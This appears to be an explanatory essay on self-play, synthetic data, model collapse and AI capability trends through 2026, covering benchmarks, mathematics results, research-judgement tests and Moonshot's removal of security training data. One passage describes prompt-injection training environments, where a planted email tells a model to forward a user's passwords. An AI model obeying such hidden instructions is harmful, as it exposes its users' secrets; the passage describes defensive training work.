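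*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, suggests that the earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. After more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. These results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements, since a short run may mostly make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and a longer run may enable it to solve new ones.

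For models that mark their own work, the newer evidence favours the more pessimistic view. Qi and colleagues found that self-marking raised scores when models had one attempt at a problem but barely changed them when models had 32. They also tested two models trained with Absolute Zero. On four of five tests, both did worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own finished version of a model of the same size. The comparison was not controlled, because Alibaba had trained its version on a great deal of other material, but it suggests that ordinary training would also have brought out some of the abilities the models gained from Absolute Zero.

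Having a model mark its own answers is a poor test of reinforcement learning in general, because the model cannot learn from a right answer it fails to recognise. An external verifier can reward a correct solution that the model would have rejected.

The distinction between gaining an ability and becoming more reliable is also partly a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it has some chance of producing any solution. If training raises its success rate on a problem from one in a billion to one in two, it has technically only become more reliable, but its users would say it had gained an ability. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, through many small steps that were each likely enough to occur.

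Language models can also improve through self-play if they have problems of intermediate difficulty. A fixed set of problems may contain some that the model solves half the time and others that it never solves, with nothing in between. This gap is a good reason to train a proposer, a model that writes new problems, as long as it can write the missing ones and something can check the answers.

### Model collapse

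Training on model-written text can also make a model worse. Suppose 100 sentences about swans include one about a black swan. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1% chance of mentioning a black swan. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second model that learns only from those sentences will never write about black swans, and neither will its successors.

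Even if the black swan survives the first round, it can disappear in a later one. The chance that it is gone after ten rounds is more than 80%. Rare content disappears by chance, even though no model makes a mistake about the sentences it sees, and nothing in the process brings it back. Real models also add errors, which later models learn.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Quality fell over the generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation.

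The experiment shows the risk of replacing human text with unfiltered model output, which developers have little reason to do. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, mixed synthetic text with human text. So the result doesn't show that synthetic data generally makes models worse.

Keeping human data prevents the loss in the swan example. If every model trains on the original 100 sentences as well as 100 new ones, black swans always make up at least 0.5% of the data. R-Few is a more practical version of the same idea. Huang and colleagues also found that a model trained through self-play with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the human-labelled problems.

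A verifier can remove false statements, such as a sentence about green swans, but it cannot restore true ones that models no longer produce, such as a mention of a black swan. Filtering therefore protects accuracy better than variety. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, two rounds of marking its own work evidently did Gemma 3 4B no lasting damage, and accurate marking was still very valuable afterwards. A third round of self-marking brought the model to at most 44.1%, while a third round with the true answers brought it to 52.6%.

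New information can restore what a closed process has lost, as when someone goes to Australia and writes about the swans there. SPICE gets new information from documents, and Dr. Zero gets it from searching. Absolute Zero gets it on a smaller scale by running programs, because Python may return an output that the model did not expect.

### Whether a model's language would drift

The blog post *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that self-play suits games much better than language. A group of people who spent a year playing only tic-tac-toe would end up with the same strategy as everyone else, because the rules determine which strategies win. But an isolated group develops its own dialect, because nothing makes its speech converge with anyone else's. The post predicts that a language model talking to itself would likewise become harder for people to understand.

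There is some evidence that models can drift away from readable language when they learn to reason without human examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it human-written reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed different languages. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward clear writing. DeepSeek reduced the mixing by adding a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, and it used human examples to make its next model's reasoning easier to read. Drift therefore seems manageable for developers who continue to use some human text.

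The post's other, more troubling analogy is to discussions among people who already agree. Their views tend to become more extreme, partly because they hear mostly arguments for one side. A model that talks only to itself also has a limited supply of arguments, so its misconceptions could grow, and R-Zero's vote has this weakness.

*Self-Play By Analogy* accepts that a model could learn productively from self-play if its ideas could be tested against the world. Absolute Zero partly meets this condition, because a model that is wrong about what a program does loses its reward however often it repeats the mistake. The paper's argument is therefore strong against a model talking only to itself, but much weaker against one practicing with a verifier. The argument also allows that a model could become more consistent by talking to itself, which would be useful where its existing beliefs are mostly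 right.

### Pre-training without human data

All these methods start from a model already trained on a lot of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random parameters instead. A generator network writes programs in a very simple programming language in which every string of symbols runs without an error. The programs produce sequences of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, images and sound. A second network, the learner, learns to predict the next byte.

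Cowsik and colleagues measured how a new sequence would change the learner's parameters, and gave the generator a high reward when this change was closely related to how the parameters had changed over the second half of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and a random one causes changes unrelated to what it has been learning. Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would not work, because it could get the highest reward by producing random bytes, which are impossible to predict.

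The generator soon found programs for well-known mathematical sequences. By round 512, it had found one that printed the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to find it, on average.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on human text, computer code, images, music and speech. They had used some natural data to choose the training settings but none to train the networks. Loss fell predictably as they used more computing power, and it fell much more slowly for a learner trained on randomly chosen programs. The learner could also work out simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples.

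This is less mysterious than it sounds, because very different kinds of data share some patterns. If a story mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms Oka", a model that has learned to copy earlier sequences can predict "for" without knowing any English. To express this, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/F^β + C/S^γ

Here F is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, and S is the amount of general structure, such as copying and repetition. Self-play can increase S for as long as there is computing power to run it, but not F, because running abstract programs cannot reveal the capital of France or the result of an experiment.

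Self-play could still reduce how much natural data a model needs. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on natural data until the networks stopped improving. A network that had first been through self-play needed 35% fewer audio tokens and 28% fewer image tokens than one that started from random parameters. By the end, the difference in loss between them had become small. The comparison leaves out the computing power used for self-play, although one network trained this way can serve as the starting point for many others.

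Sequences from artificial grammars that people designed were better training data for text and code than self-play. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the method would help a model that has already learned copying and repetition from trillions of tokens of human text.

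## What happened to AI capabilities as human text grew scarce

In late 2024, shortly before his "peak data" talk, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Leaks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described the same trend, and prominent sceptics concluded that deep learning, the method behind these companies' models, was hitting a wall. The Centre for Future Generations think tank's essay *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that only pre-training had slowed. Developers were still making rapid progress with post-training, which is everything they do to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. They had also begun to sell models that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

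The sceptics expected capability gains to shrink from 2025 onwards, whereas the essay's forecast was that they would continue without much more text. The training sets that developers disclose have stayed roughly the same size since early 2025, so the results since then are a fair test of the two forecasts.

### A broad index of capability

No single test can track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that each model needs scores on at least four of the more than three dozen tests. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

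Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the best ordinary models and the best reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and the reasoning models by 14.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130 |
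| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Yes | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162 |

If the older trend had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144, 18 to 19 points less than Claude Fable 5. So gains on these benchmarks sped up at about the time the sceptics expected them to slow.

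It is harder to say whether pre-training itself had levelled off. GPT-4.5, the last model on the older trend, scored about two points above the trend line, so it showed no sign of flattening. But the index tracks progress over time rather than per dollar, and developers were spending more on each new model. Each extra dollar of pre-training may have produced a smaller gain than before, as Sutskever suggested, even while annual gains held up.

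No model released between June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score. That gap is too short to be strong evidence of a plateau, since GPT-4 led for almost a year before the faster trend began. The data also end before GPT-6.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, a report from April 2026, compared the index with other measures, including METR's estimate of the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Few benchmarks outside programming and mathematics cover enough years to show a trend.

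### Mathematics beyond the textbooks

AI models improved greatly at mathematics. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of an Epoch AI benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

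A near-perfect score on Tier 4 is probably better than any one mathematician could achieve, but it cannot show that models have gone beyond human knowledge, because mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers.

Open problems provide that test, since nobody has written down a solution for a model to learn. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, either by AI systems or by people relying heavily on AI. The previous record for a whole year was four, and 32 is more than the total for 1992 to 2025.

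Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI systems don't mostly search for counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying a great many cases.

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that volunteers who maintain the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035.

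These results are a serious problem for the view that AI systems level off at the frontier of human knowledge. Timothy B. Lee expected progress to slow there, but in mathematics AI systems pushed past that frontier faster than people had been extending it. Lee thought that discoveries often needed trial and error in the physical world, which mathematics does not require. Yudkowsky concluded that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which leaves open how good they will make it at anything else.

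### Judging which research is worth doing

People cannot definitively test research proposals, for example, because a proposal's value may not be clear for years. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly that one proposal was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

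Sixty per cent is about 55 pairs out of 92. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 4% of the time, so the score is only modest evidence that the model could judge the proposals at all. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a rerun in November in which two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored lower. These results show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same companies' models have made in mathematics. They don't show that judgement is getting worse either, since a score on 92 pairs can easily move five points by luck.

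*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with papers that human researchers later published in four areas of computer science. The proposals fell well short of the papers. The agents were better at identifying the directions researchers were following than at turning those directions into the specific approaches researchers chose.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the opposite in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. The two results may differ because *IdeaTaste* gives higher scores to proposals that resemble what people did next, so an excellent approach that nobody tried would score badly.

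TASTE has a similar limitation, the one Cunningham noted, because human opinion determines the right answer. It can still show that a model's judgement is worse than the experts', as its results have so far.

### A test of judgement with a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a different part of research judgement: how well a model chooses experiments once it has a problem to work on. It used eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting data for pre-training. The model describes an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. The same separate coding agent writes and runs the code in every attempt, so being a good programmer gives no advantage. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one specialised AI chip.

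Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the tasks, with at least two experts per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

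This multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since, so the models are getting much quicker at reaching good results. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Feedback may explain why a model does so well here and so badly on TASTE. In TasteVal, the researcher receives a score after every experiment and can discard ideas that don't work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The lower figure also probably understates how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions, because the experts had worked with the scores visible. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can choose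 experiments well mostly because it can see which ones worked.

The models also didn't invent much. Another model searched the literature to classify 540 of their final submissions and found that most combined published methods and none had a major component that was entirely new. But the human experts invented nothing new either, and only 8% of their submissions changed a published component, so this is weak evidence that the models lack something people have. Forty hours may be too short for invention, or the tasks may not have required it. The best experts were better at judging improvements. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

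In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The results in mathematics and on TASTE fit their description. TasteVal suggests a slightly different dividing line, because choosing experiments is open-ended but has a measurable result. If so, models may be able to close much of the gap wherever somebody finds a way to measure success.

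Some of the gap could also be due to how progress is measured. If a model became much better at writing proofs, its proofs would soon show the improvement, but if it became much better at giving strategic advice, the improvement might go unnoticed for years. This cannot explain why models do worse than people on TASTE, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of measured progress elsewhere as proof that there was none.

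### Where the gains came from

The clearest evidence that something other than more text caused the acceleration comes from two models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its reasoning model R1 was built from the same pre-trained network as its ordinary model V3, so both learned from the same text during pre-training. V3, released in December 2024, scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, while R1, released less than a month later, scores 140. The main difference was reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers, which also taught R1 to reason at greater length. This training added as much as a year of progress on the older trend.

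Longer reasoning can help even without further training. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting, and the model became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the uncertainty range includes no improvement. The CFG essay pointed out in 2024 that a model finds more correct answers when it thinks for longer, and that developers could train the next version on those answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches in a similar way.

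Self-play has not replaced human data, which AI companies have been buying more of than ever. According to Transformer, their spending on data from outside suppliers has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year. That is still much less than the tens of billions they spend on computing power, but some of that computing power is also used to make data. The share is about 20% by some guesses, which would add billions more for each company.

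Some of the money pays for expert demonstrations and some for training environments. Trajectory Labs, for example, builds environments that teach models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. One such environment might contain a simulated inbox, a request to summarise the day's messages, and an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. The verifier would check whether the model had forwarded them.

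Writing the software is easier than finding people to write the attacks. A strong model learns nothing from a crude attack, so the builder needs red teamers, specialists who can write attacks that might succeed. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He said that other fields have the same shortage, and that building environments too quickly just produces "slop". Recordings of experts at work don't yet solve the problem, because they are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

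Training in these environments is reinforcement learning, but it is usually not self-play. The table shows how much of the work people still do.

| Method | Source of the problems | Source of the attempts | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | People | People | Similarity to the human example |
| Expert-built environments | People | The model | A test that people designed |
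| Absolute Zero | The model | The model | Running the program |
| AlphaGo Zero | The program's own games | The program | The rules of Go |

People had to describe the rules of Go only once, but in an expert-built environment they have to supply new problems whenever the model masters the old ones. Human data therefore still limits progress, although a page of good problems and tests may improve a model far more than a page of ordinary text.

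Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because models can write their own problems and computers can check the answers. This may help explain why AI progressed so much faster in mathematics than in other fields. Mathematicians may also have already written down an unusually large number of good problems. Companies rarely publish how much of their training uses problems written by models and how much uses problems written by people, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more.

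Developers also publish little about how much reinforcement learning they use. The CFG essay cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that post-training could soon cost more than pre-training. Continued progress after text ran short is less surprising given that developers moved a great deal of money to another method. The present pace may therefore depend on how long they can keep increasing that spending.

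### Removing a subject from the training data

If Tom Reed's argument about coverage is right, and models become good mainly at what they have practised, then removing a subject from training should leave them weak at it. The Chinese company Moonshot ran something close to this experiment in October 2026, for safety reasons.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) presents learning through interaction as a way to go beyond static human examples and reach superhuman abilities. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Moonshot's latest model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains at once. Moonshot does not say how much compute this took.

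Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning problems. Because anyone can download the finished model, Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

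To measure the effect, Moonshot gave models a short hint and the source code of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel. A model succeeded if, within three attempts, it made the program run code the model chose. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
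| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the security material | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |

The full training raised the score by 57 points, and 48 of those points remained when Moonshot removed the security material, so most of the improvement came from other material. This is a problem for the claim that skills depend on direct practice, since general programming practice seems to have carried over very well to hacking.

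However, the removed material mattered more than the 9.5-point difference suggests. A model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve, so it helps to compare failure rates. Without the security material, the model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% it failed with it. If the remaining tasks are the hardest, specialised practice may be most valuable for the last part of a skill, which is often what distinguishes an expert.

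K3.1 Pro also had some prior knowledge of the subject, because it started from Kimi K3, which had been pre-trained on whatever its corpus contained about computer security and could already exploit a third of the flaws. The related skills had a verifier too, because programming tasks come with tests.

Hacking is also close to ordinary programming, since both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and trying changes until something works. The Kimi result shows that practice can carry over to a similar skill, which makes gaps in the training data less serious. It is much weaker evidence that practice at programming would teach a model to run a hospital, where both the existing knowledge and the feedback are different.

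Some of Kimi's progress might also have come from training on stronger models' outputs. Transformer reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company of training on Claude's outputs without permission. A company behind the leaders can learn from their models much as a club player learns from a professional, so its progress doesn't show how far the leaders can get without stronger models to learn from. Comparing the versions with and without the security material avoids most of this problem, since both presumably had the same access to other models' outputs.

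### What continued progress can and cannot settle

The evidence is strongest against the forecast that AI would stop near human level once it had learned what people know. That forecast has failed in mathematics. The weaker prediction that gains would slow has been wrong on the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, though it could still be true of work those benchmarks leave out. The claim that one training method was approaching its limit has not been refuted, and developers' shift towards reinforcement learning is roughly what one would expect if it was correct.

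None of this shows what would happen if human text ran out, because developers appear to have used only part of the stock and all the leading models still start from trillions of tokens of text. A language model trained without human text, as AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, would be a different test.

The shortage may also have moved to other kinds of data without yet slowing progress. METR considered this in its November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic and, as Globaia summarises it, saw no clear bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms over the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is still useful because METR is an outside group that had unusual access to a leading company.

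The record also doesn't separate the effects of self-play from those of human-made problems, because developers used both at once. A company could test this by training two copies of a model with the same computing budget, giving one a growing supply of expert-built environments and making the other write its own problems after the first month. If the second kept pace outside mathematics and programming, the case for self-play would be much stronger. Companies' willingness to pay billions for human work suggests that they don't expect self-play to keep pace yet, but they might pay for even a small advantage over competitors.

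Reed and Tom Davidson would both have expected something like the pattern so far, with faster gains where feedback is quick. They disagree about whether AI systems will soon learn unfamiliar work from as little experience as a person needs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test of this, in which models tried to improve at a complex board game by playing it. They struggled, even though the game has clear rules and a definite result. A verifier was evidently not enough for models that learn slowly from each attempt. This supports Reed's doubts about current systems, but it does not rule out the more efficient algorithm that Davidson expects.
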